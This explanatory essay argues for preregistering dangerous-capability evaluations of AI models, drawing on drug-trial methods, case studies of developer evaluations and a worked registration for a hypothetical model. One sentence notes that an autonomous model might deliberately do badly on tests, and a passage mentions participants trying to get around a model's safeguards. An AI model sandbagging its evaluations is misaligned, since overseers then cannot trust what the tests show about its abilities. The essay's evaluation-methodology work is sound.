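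The scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, can affect a score as much as effort does. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% on Terminal-Bench with a standard scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's score. But some choices hardly matter. A new prompt raised Opus 4.6's score on a software engineering benchmark only from 80.8% to 81.4%.

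The answer format can determine whether a new model looks better than its predecessor. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI had its models pick the single correct answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later asked the models to identify every correct answer, which is harder. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably hit a ceiling that hid the improvement.

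### Picking from five results

Suppose Tessel's developer has five defensible set-ups, and each has an independent 50% chance of putting Tessel below the threshold. If the developer commits to one in advance, it has a 50% chance of reporting "below". If it runs all five and reports the lowest score, it will report "below" unless every score is above the threshold, so the chance rises to 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). If it reports the highest score instead, the chance falls to 3%.

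In practice, scores from different set-ups are correlated because they all test the same model. If the scores are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, reporting the lowest score gives a "below" verdict 83% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, this falls to 71%, still well above 50%. The freedom to choose a set-up matters less when a model is far from the threshold, because most set-ups then give the same verdict.

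Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how widely results can vary on a question about model behavior. Anchoring is people's tendency to let a number they have just heard influence an estimate. Someone asked whether the Nile is longer than 10,000 miles will tend to guess a greater length than someone asked whether it is longer than 500. Vaccaro tested whether language models do the same, using every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications.

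On Vaccaro's index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below zero to above 1.0. A researcher could have picked a specification showing that AI models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that their answers shift away from the anchor.

Vaccaro calls this an illustration, and it exaggerates how much freedom a capability evaluation allows. Some of the spread presumably reflects real differences between the nine models. A developer testing one model would have 270 specifications to choose from, which is still far more than five, and the highest and lowest of even 270 noisy results will be far apart.

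Vaccaro quotes a group of economists, Horton and colleagues, who argued that preregistration offers little when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can run it again. Vaccaro replied that cheap experiments are the ones where researchers can keep trying until something works, without anyone else seeing the attempts. Vaccaro seems right about benchmarks. Outsiders often can't rerun them because the model is unreleased or the questions are private. Even when they can, rerunning the published set-up won't tell them how many other set-ups the developer tried first.

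### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private model variants on the site shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Developers could see their private variants' scores and did not have to publish them.

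To find out how much this might help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error of about 20 points either way. That is true, but a developer with 27 entries can benefit from the margin of error, because its highest score is probably due partly to luck. Arena put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in. The simulations by Singh and colleagues suggested much larger gains, but Arena said these depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed.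 Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

Arena also said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test several variants. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows this, but Arena now labels a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the public release. This is a sensible remedy because a variant that won by luck before release should lose its advantage in the later voting.

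Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not show how Meta chose what to release. Picking the best of several real variants is also ordinary product development. But the case shows that a developer can test dozens of versions without the public knowing. A developer is tempted to publish its highest score on a leaderboard, but one worried about crossing a capability threshold would prefer to publish its lowest.

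### A correction that favoured the reassuring answer

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the dispute over its statistics is still instructive. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students and gave them five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which participants had used the model scored the answers out of 10.

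GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. With five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, OpenAI had 50 possible comparisons, so it applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each one. None of the differences was statistically significant after the correction, and OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift". It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure.

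The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the correction was a mistake. He argued that the study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate, and that one question needs no correction. He guessed that the error was inadvertent and called for a single preregistered test. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also identified the correction as the core of the dispute.

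A correction for multiple comparisons makes it harder to find a statistically significant effect. This works against a drug company trying to show that its drug works, but it helps an AI developer that would prefer to find no danger. OpenAI acknowledged the problem, writing that standard statistical methods are designed to limit false alarms, while a missed danger could do far more harm. Even without the correction, OpenAI's study could detect only very large effects because it had about 25 people in each arm.

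But Marcus, too, chose his test after seeing the results. Total accuracy is a natural outcome to test, and correcting for multiple comparisons is natural when someone has really made dozens of them. If OpenAI had publicly named total accuracy as its primary outcome before recruiting anyone, there would have been little to argue about. OpenAI does not seem to have been hiding anything, since critics learned of the uncorrected result from its own footnote. It also interpreted the findings as a sign that GPT-4 might help experts.

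OpenAI also had to choose a threshold. It treated a score of 8 out of 10 as worrying and reported results for other cut-offs in an appendix. Experts with GPT-4 reached scores of 7 and 8 somewhat more often than those without it, but neither difference was significant. Hardly anyone scored 9 or 10 on most tasks, so a developer using either cut-off could have learned almost nothing and still reported no significant effect.

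### What the people without the model can use

A drug company can weaken the comparator to make its product look good, whereas an AI developer can strengthen the comparator or weaken its model to make the model look harmless.

Several features of OpenAI's study probably made GPT-4 look less useful. The experts had a version that answered dangerous questions, but the students had the ordinary one and spent some time trying to get around its safeguards. Neither version could browse the web or analyse data. Participants worked alone in sessions of up to five hours, although nearly all finished in time. OpenAI disclosed all of these limits and gave security as the reason for most of them, which is a reasonable concern when the task is to plan a biological attack.

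The verdict can depend on the comparator. Suppose people score 3 out of 10 with a search engine, 6 with last year's best public AI model, and 7 with Tessel. Tessel's uplift is 4 points over the search engine and 1 point over last year's model. If the developer's threshold for concern is 2 points, Tessel exceeds it only when compared with the search engine. Comparing Tessel with last year's model is defensible, because it shows what releasing Tessel would add to what people already have. But a developer that always did this could release a series of models that each added one point, and none would cross the threshold. OpenAI's current framework avoids this by specifying the tools available in 2021 as the comparator.

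Different kinds of test can also give conflicting results. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on a range of biology tasks, but in an uplift trial with experts, people using Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower and made slightly more critical errors than those using Opus 4.5. Anthropic published both findings and judged that the model had not crossed its next biological threshold, though it acknowledged that the decision was less clear than it would have liked. If Anthropic had published only the uplift trial, Opus 4.6 would have looked slightly less capable than Opus 4.5.

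### From benchmarks to a staff survey

Anthropic also had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It had set scores on automated tests below which it could easily rule this out, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic then ruled the capability out based mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of the 16 thought the model had it.

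METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that five of the 16 employees surveyed had not initially chosen the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the other 11. This is like a drug trial that re-examines only the patients who did badly.

The survey's wording was also a problem. The lowest answer was a less than 50% chance within three months, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. The survey's title named the threshold, and the questions in its key table were about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". In its original review, METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no, although this person had never directly answered the question. METR expected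 Anthropic to correct the report.

Anthropic's explanation was that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This is plausible, because the threshold is demanding and the automated tests covered only short tasks. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and on months of public use. It thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish the conclusion.

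This looks rather like a drug company replacing its primary outcome after a disappointing result, though the comparison isn't entirely fair. Anthropic had meant the scores to identify models clearly below the threshold, so a model that reached them needed a closer look but had not necessarily crossed it. Anthropic also disclosed the change and had little to gain from it. Crossing the threshold would have required a certain level of security, which was already in place, and a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, which Anthropic prepared anyway.

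But Anthropic doesn't appear to have said in advance what the closer look would involve or how many worried employees would count as a crossing. So when five people gave inconvenient answers, it had to decide how to handle those answers after reading them. In April 2026 Anthropic again included an internal survey when it assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### Moving the line

A developer can also keep its tests and change the criteria. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic introduced stronger protections alongside Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet. The earlier standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to withstand. The revision excluded more of the company's own employees. Anthropic considered the change minor and recorded it in a public changelog.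 The change affected safeguards rather than a capability threshold, but its timing gave critics an obvious reason for suspicion.

Anthropic once promised something close to preregistration. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company's 2023 policy committed it to define "warning sign evaluations" for the next level of capability before it trained models at the current one. A later version of the policy described the next level in general terms but did not include those evaluations. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the company couldn't change the policy at will, because the board had to approve changes. Board approval does constrain the company, but it doesn't let outsiders check whether the company had seen a model's results before it made a change.

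Threshold definitions have continued to shift. In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level work and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had reworded its thresholds again by August 2026. The threshold for new biological weapons now covered only models that could substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring the others. He also predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold.

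Some of these changes are surely improvements. Developers wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew what the models would be like, and a company that kept a badly drafted one would be testing for the wrong thing. But outsiders can't easily tell which changes are improvements, particularly when a change comes just before a release.

### What model reports leave out

Readers could judge many of these choices for themselves if developers described them fully. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Under this standard, a report should explain, among other things, which version of the model the developer tested, how it handled safeguards and how people performed on the same questions. It should also state which results would have shown its conclusion to be wrong and whether the developer had preregistered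 them.

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against this standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria were not even partially met by any report. None gave example questions or a complete account of elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts used to bring out a model's best performance. None specified what would have proved its conclusion wrong.

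Leaving out a human comparison can make a model's results hard to judge. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, but not with people. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and might have equalled them on the other three. But on one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, which biases the comparison in the model's favour.

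The audit probably made the industry look better than it was, because the three reports were among the most detailed available and some companies published almost nothing. But it was probably also harsh on the reports, since all three came out before the standard existed. The auditors had also helped write the standard, and grading the reports took some judgement.

McCaslin and colleagues raised another omission, reporting results only for a model with its safeguards switched on. Such a model may refuse most of the questions and look incapable, but prove dangerous once somebody bypasses the safeguards.

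Poor reporting doesn't imply bad intentions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models. Of the papers they could read in full, only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Among those that tested reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% said whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor explicitly avoided accusing anyone of bad faith. Academics have no capability threshold to stay under, so many must be leaving these details out from habit, and developers may be doing the same.

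### Flexibility and abuse

None of these cases shows a developer hiding a result that put a model over a threshold and publishing a more reassuring one. In several, the innocent explanation is more plausible. SecureBio published its recommended version of the virology test only after OpenAI had released its report on o3, so OpenAI can't have ignored the advice. Developers also work in a hurry. Anthropic acknowledged using Opus 4.6 itself to debug its evaluations and fix problems under time pressure, and people under that pressure will make decisions late whether or not they have a motive to favor one result.

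Developers have also volunteered much of the inconvenient evidence. Anthropic disclosed that an experimental scaffold had doubled a score and that some of its staff thought Opus 4.6 might already meet the research threshold if given powerful enough tools. A company determined to mislead would probably have left both out.

However, the lack of a proven case is weak evidence that nobody has done it. Ethics committees and the FDA held drug trial plans written before the results, so researchers could prove that trials had switched outcomes. For most AI evaluations, no outsider holds such a plan. If Tessel's developer ran five set-ups and published the lowest score, its report could look the same as if it had run only one.

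## Why showing that a capability is absent needs a stronger plan

A registered plan would expose a developer that ran five set-ups and published only the lowest score, but not one that registered a single weak set-up, followed it exactly and found nothing. Suppose a developer registers a test that gives its model one attempt at each question, no tools and a small token budget. The model does badly and the developer reports every figure. Anyone who compares the report with the plan will find no deviation, but the model may still be dangerous.

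A rule-out claim is the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Drug companies make fewer claims of this kind. They are usually tempted to produce false positives, which registration makes less likely by limiting how many chances a company gives itself to get a positive result. Careless work mostly hurts the company, because if patients on velatrine forget their pills or fill in their diaries badly, the drug will look less effective than it is. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline, notes that placebo-controlled trials therefore have a built-in incentive for excellence.

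A developer near a capability threshold has the opposite incentive, to score low. Poor prompts, too few attempts and a model that refuses half the questions all tend to lower the score, and the developer can run such a test in good faith. It can get a low score without hiding any results if it stops improving the test once it is satisfied with the score.

A positive result from an unplanned test is also stronger evidence here than in a clinical trial. If velatrine's maker runs twenty unplanned analyses and one finds a benefit, readers should suspect luck. But if one of twenty unplanned prompts gets Tessel to complete a dangerous task, Tessel can do the task, unless it merely guessed right on a multiple-choice question. So a plan for a rule-out claim should set a minimum effort, which the developer may exceed as long as it reports everything it tried.

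### How drug trials show that a difference is small

Drug companies sometimes want to find no difference. Suppose velatrine is cheaper than caldrexin, the established migraine drug, and its maker wants to show that it works nearly as well. The maker would run a non-inferiority trial, which tries to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Here the maker sets the margin at one migraine day a month. The trial succeeds only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the number of extra migraine days a month on velatrine, compared with caldrexin, is below one.

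Caldrexin actually prevents four migraine days a month and velatrine three, so velatrine should fail. If the trial measures this one-day shortfall to within 0.4 days either way, a typical interval runs from 0.6 to 1.4 days, and velatrine fails. But suppose half the patients in each group never take their pills. Caldrexin then prevents two days on average and velatrine one and a half. The shortfall shrinks to half a day, the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9 days, and velatrine passes because so many patients didn't take their pills.

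That trial lacked assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference if there is one. According to the FDA's guideline, finding a difference proves that a trial could detect one, but finding none does not, so the company needs separate evidence. The best evidence comes from a third group on placebo. If caldrexin beats placebo by only two days instead of its usual four, something has gone wrong. Without a placebo group, the company has to argue from earlier trials that its own was sensitive enough. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency expects companies to set out in the protocol how they will assess assay sensitivity.

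E9, a companion guideline on statistics also issued by the FDA, warns against treating a non-significant result as proof that two treatments are equivalent. A trial with ten patients would rarely find a significant difference. Requiring the whole interval to stay below a margin gives the company a reason to recruit enough people, because a tiny trial has a wide interval that will usually cross the margin. Copying that rule would give AI developers a reason to run larger tests but not to write better prompts, since bad prompting lowers the entire interval, just as the untaken pills did.

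### Where margins come from

A margin needs a justification, but researchers often give none. Wangge, Klungel and colleagues (2010), in *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, looked at 232 drug trials. The articles stated the margin for 97.8% of the trials but explained the choice for only 45.7%. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* found an explanation for 115 of 273 margins, and only 47 were based on past evidence about how well the comparator works. In a later review, *Non-Inferiority Trials*, about half of the articles justified the margin.

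Commercial motives can't be the whole reason. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a justification for the margin in 62 of 114 trials (54%). Most of these justifications were based on what clinicians or patients would consider unimportant, but three were based on the difference the trial could detect. That is backwards, like setting a capability threshold at whatever score the available test can rule out.

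The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages companies from setting or changing a margin after the trial, because it would be hard to show that the data had not influenced the choice. The equivalent in an AI evaluation is the score or success rate that would count as crossing the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and a registered plan could set those criteria before anyone tests the model.

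### Proving that the test could have found something

Drug regulators already have a procedure for ruling out one dangerous side effect. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram, and this can set off a dangerous heart rhythm. The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2022) describes how companies test for it. Volunteers take the new drug, a placebo or a positive control, which is a drug known to lengthen the interval. The company has to show that the study can detect a lengthening of about 5 milliseconds. If it can, and the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the new drug is below 10 milliseconds, the company has generally ruled out an effect large enough to require closer heart monitoring in later trials.

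Two details carry over well to AI. A positive control with a very large effect is poor evidence that a study is sensitive enough, because a study that detects a large change might still miss a small one. And a company doesn't need a separate positive control if it has tested the drug at concentrations well above the highest that patients are likely to reach, commonly twice as high, because if nothing happens at those concentrations, ordinary use is probably safe.

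| Drug trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Margin | The score or success rate that would count as crossing the threshold |
| Assay sensitivity | Evidence that the elicitation brings out abilities a model really has |
| Positive control | A model, or a group of people, with a known ability that the test should detect |
| Testing above the normal dose | More attempts, better tools and more skilled prompting than a likely misuser would have |
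| Patients taking their pills | A model that doesn't refuse, and participants who actually use it |

Tessel's developer could use an older model as a positive control. Suppose an outside team has already got that model to score 70% on a similar test. The developer gives the model to its own testers without telling them the score. If they reach only 40%, their low score for Tessel is weak evidence that Tessel lacks the capability. If they reach 70%, they have shown some skill, though perhaps not with Tessel, which may respond to different techniques. Drug companies face the same difficulty when they rely on old trials to show that a new trial could have detected a drug's effect.

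Without evidence of this kind, a low score is ambiguous. McCaslin and colleagues noted that readers of model reports may be unable to tell whether a model did badly because it lacked the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out.

### How many failures are enough

Suppose Tessel attempts a dangerous task 20 times and fails every time. Its true success rate might be zero, but it might also be 5%, since a model with that rate has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.95²⁰). The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which 20 straight failures would have only a 5% chance of happening, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this bound.

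A low success rate can still be dangerous if someone can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The last column below applies the same calculation to the upper bounds.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
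| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Even if a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be high enough that someone who tried ten times would probably succeed. Whether this matters depends on the task. A hacker can see at once whether an exploit works and try again with almost no effort, but someone following a faulty laboratory procedure may lose weeks before finding out.

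These figures assume that the attempts are independent and equally difficult, and they apply only to the set-up tested. If Tessel fails 300 times without web access, its developer still doesn't know whether it would fail with web access. Twenty attempts by skilled testers with good tools might be more informative.

### A registered trial with a null result

Uplift studies come closer to the real threat than benchmarks do, but they have much smaller samples. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no hands-on laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without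 their safety classifiers. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete, without instruction, five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The team registered the trial before the participants started. It also registered when it would draw numbers from a public source of randomness to assign people to groups, so nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the outcome. It registered the analysis plan during the trial, but before the analysts knew who had used AI. The staff who judged the samples didn't know either.

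The team changed some criteria during and after the trial. On the second day, for instance, it added an easier standard for the first task because so few people were passing. After the trial ended, it lowered the amount of virus that counted as success in another task, citing experimental constraints. Although this change came late, the team made it before learning which group it would help, and disclosed it.

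The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The best estimate is that AI slightly reduced the success rate, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The secondary results mostly favoured AI. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Whether this result is significant therefore depends on whom the analysis counts, as with the 40 people who quit the velatrine trial. Hong and colleagues reported both versions, but a developer trying to stay under a threshold could have published only the non-significant result, and a campaigner could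 have published only the significant one.

People with AI also got further into the tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Pooling all five tasks in a statistical model gave an estimated improvement of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team devised this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome, but it is probably a better guide to what happened than "no effect".

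The trial had less statistical power than planned because the tasks proved too difficult for most participants. The team had chosen its sample size assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the observed completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. When hardly anyone can pass a test even with help, it is hard to show that help matters. A third group with a human tutor would have served as a positive control. If tutored novices had failed just as often, readers would have known that the trial could not detect much.

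Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect an improvement, not to exclude one, so they set no margin. They noted that experts have not agreed on how much uplift would be worrying. For these models and users, the trial gives fairly good evidence against a tripling of the completion rate, but not against a doubling. By a rough calculation, a trial with the same completion rate would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of excluding a doubling, even if AI made no difference. That is six times as many people as Active Site recruited.

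The result is also weak evidence about people who are better at using AI. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and some barely used the models. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, which suggests that participants needed more than extra prompting. Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

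The industry-funded Frontier Model Forum was one of the trial's two funders, and each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design. The registration lets outsiders check that the reassuring primary outcome was the planned one.

### What a better trial would still miss

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Several of the problems they described would make a model look less useful than it is. People in the control group may secretly use AI, which is much easier to get than an experimental drug. One expert found that a model had started refusing more requests after what appeared to be an unannounced update. Another thought that complete beginners would get little out of AI but might succeed after six months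 of learning to use it.

Some flaws could instead exaggerate the uplift. Participants know whether they have AI, and those without it might give up sooner. In the Active Site trial, the internet group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped, although both groups reported similar effort and frustration.

Even a flawless trial covers only part of the danger. Researchers have to pick one or a few routes to a weapon or a cyberattack, and finding no uplift on those doesn't rule out uplift on others. A trial also measures what people can do with a model now, while a developer about to release it needs to know what people will be able to do with it over the next few years. Paskov and colleagues concluded that no single study could establish whether a system is safe, and that decisions should be based on several studies with different designs. Only one of the 16 experts worked at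 an AI company, so developers may have solved some of these problems privately.

The experts' remedies included keeping the model version fixed, training participants to use AI, and offering an amnesty afterwards so that people in the control group could admit to cheating. One expert suggested recording in advance what the researchers expected their results to imply about the real world. This would be especially useful for a claim that a capability is absent, because the developer would have to say beforehand which routes its test did not cover and how long it expected a reassuring result to hold.

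Showing that a model lacks some capabilities may take more evidence than a developer can gather before a release. The European Medicines Agency advises drug companies in this position not to choose a margin just because a trial can achieve it, and to acknowledge that they can't show what they hoped to. An AI developer could do the same by treating the capability as present until it has better evidence. OpenAI did roughly this in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

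## What a registration for an AI evaluation would contain

If Tessel's developer decided to register its next evaluation, it could post the plan on the Open Science Framework, a website where, according to Vaccaro, researchers have already registered more than 100,000 studies. Deciding what to include in the plan would be harder. Unlike a plan for a psychology experiment, it would need to state how many tokens the model may use and what happens if the model refuses to discuss a topic such as computer viruses.

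### The existing templates

Vaccaro has drawn up a template for experiments with AI agents that fills many of these gaps. Researchers give the exact version of the model and the date they accessed it, since a company can change a model without changing its name. They include their prompts word for word and set limits on tokens, time and retries. If another AI model will grade the answers, they specify its version and instructions too. They also state how they will treat refusals, which outcome is primary and which results would lead to which conclusions, and they attest that they have not yet collected data.

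Researchers who want to try several prompts or models can list them all beforehand, report them all afterwards and register a rule for combining the results. One rule Vaccaro suggests is to report the worst case, which suits a rule-out claim well. Tessel's developer could register five set-ups and commit to reporting the highest of the five scores, so a single low score would not help it. But Vaccaro wrote the template for studies of how AI agents behave, where a result seldom obliges anyone to act. A registration for a safety evaluation also has to state what the developer will do next.

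*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes an evaluation protocol with six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register after completing the project plan, before they collect data, and add a final report at the end of the last phase to explain any deviations. They must state what they want to find out before they choose a benchmark, and justify the benchmark by more than its popularity. This order is sensible because a developer that chooses a convenient benchmark first can usually find a purpose to justify it.

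The protocol is loose in its analysis phase, where evaluators explore the data and adjust their analysis plan before running the planned analysis. They must disclose the adjustment, which is probably enough in ordinary research, but a developer near a capability threshold should also have to report the conclusion the original plan would have led to.

Carro and colleagues intended the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams. They doubt it covers everything a large company does to test a frontier model, and they don't recommend it for evaluations on very short timelines, or for uplift studies unless it is adapted. They do recommend it when results will serve as evidence in high-stakes decisions, which fairly describes a capability evaluation. So far they have illustrated it by applying it retroactively to five studies and to one hypothetical case. They say it will need a repository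 of registered plans, which they have not set up.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) builds a reporting framework from 730 recommendations in 52 papers on AI evaluation. The framework includes preregistering the design, fixing a protocol before the run and reporting pilots. A public tool based on it is already running, but it deals mostly with what evaluators publish after a run. It leaves commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, because evaluators rarely publish anything that could fill the fields for them.

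The tool covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the reported combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, developers had provided 0.0% of these settings and outside parties 16.6%. Even a short registry entry would often give more detail about how a developer ran a test than any other public source.

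A developer could complete every field in these templates and still test the wrong thing. Tessel's developer might find that the model can't write new software exploits and conclude that it can't break into a company, but Tessel might still get in with a stolen password. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposed that regulators require developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. For an existing model, the three main assumptions are that the developer has thought of every relevant route to harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones, and that the testers brought out the model's full abilities. Outside experts would review the developer's arguments, and development could not continue if the arguments were inadequate.

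Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to defend these assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model. They saw no way to do so for a model acting on its own, which might find routes that no human had considered or deliberately do badly on the test. Applied strictly, their proposal would therefore halt a lot of development, and governments may be unwilling to do that. But a list of assumptions takes little effort to write, and it belongs in a registry entry even if a weak assumption doesn't halt development.

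### What governments recommend

Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, completed their first joint guidance on testing AI in July 2026 (UK AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The network's *Best Practice* calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations, but only in its glossary. Under the definition there, evaluators should document, review and approve their experiments, and even draft the report of the results, before they start setting up the model.

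The main text recommends parts of preregistration without using the term. It says evaluators should define in advance what they want to measure, record each change to a prompt or setting and its effect, and list the settings they discarded. They should also report final results on questions they didn't use for tuning. An evaluator could do all of this without giving anyone else a dated copy of the plan.

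The guidance is also for outside evaluators who run automated tests, mostly with existing benchmarks. It leaves uplift studies and tests of AI agents to other documents. Those tests come closest to measuring whether a model can help a novice make a weapon or can break into a network by itself.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on automated benchmarks, known as AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced the draft, describes practices in three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement doesn't mention preregistration, and following the draft is voluntary. In November the agency asked for comments on a second draft, about uplift studies, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*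 (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

According to Carro and colleagues, the AI Security Institute, a government tester, reported in 2024 that it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality, though it gave few details of how. Some individual studies have also been preregistered, such as Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial with novices.

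### A worked entry

Suppose Tessel is a small, cheap model. Its developer's safety framework requires strict safeguards for any model that can break into company networks on its own, and the developer wants to show that Tessel doesn't need them. An outside contractor has built ten simulated company networks for the test and six more for practice. The registration might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
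|---|---|
| Claim | Tessel, working alone from an ordinary employee's account, cannot reliably take over a mid-sized company's network |
| Model version | Checkpoint 41, with the refusals trained out |
| Tasks | Ten networks that only the contractor has seen. Tessel succeeds if it copies a marked file from the main server |
| Elicitation budget | At least three weeks' work by four engineers on the practice networks, with any tools they like. They fix the prompt and software before the first test attempt. Tessel gets 5 million tokens per attempt |
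| Check on the engineers | They must get an older model to take over at least four practice networks. An outside team has managed five |
| Attempts | 60 per network, 600 in total |
| Refusal rule | Repeat any attempt in which Tessel refuses. More than 30 refusals make the test void |
| Grader | A program checks for the file. Two outside experts read every success and 100 random failures, without knowing the running total |
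| Aggregation | Use the network on which Tessel does best, not the average |
| Threshold | A 5% chance of success per attempt on any network |
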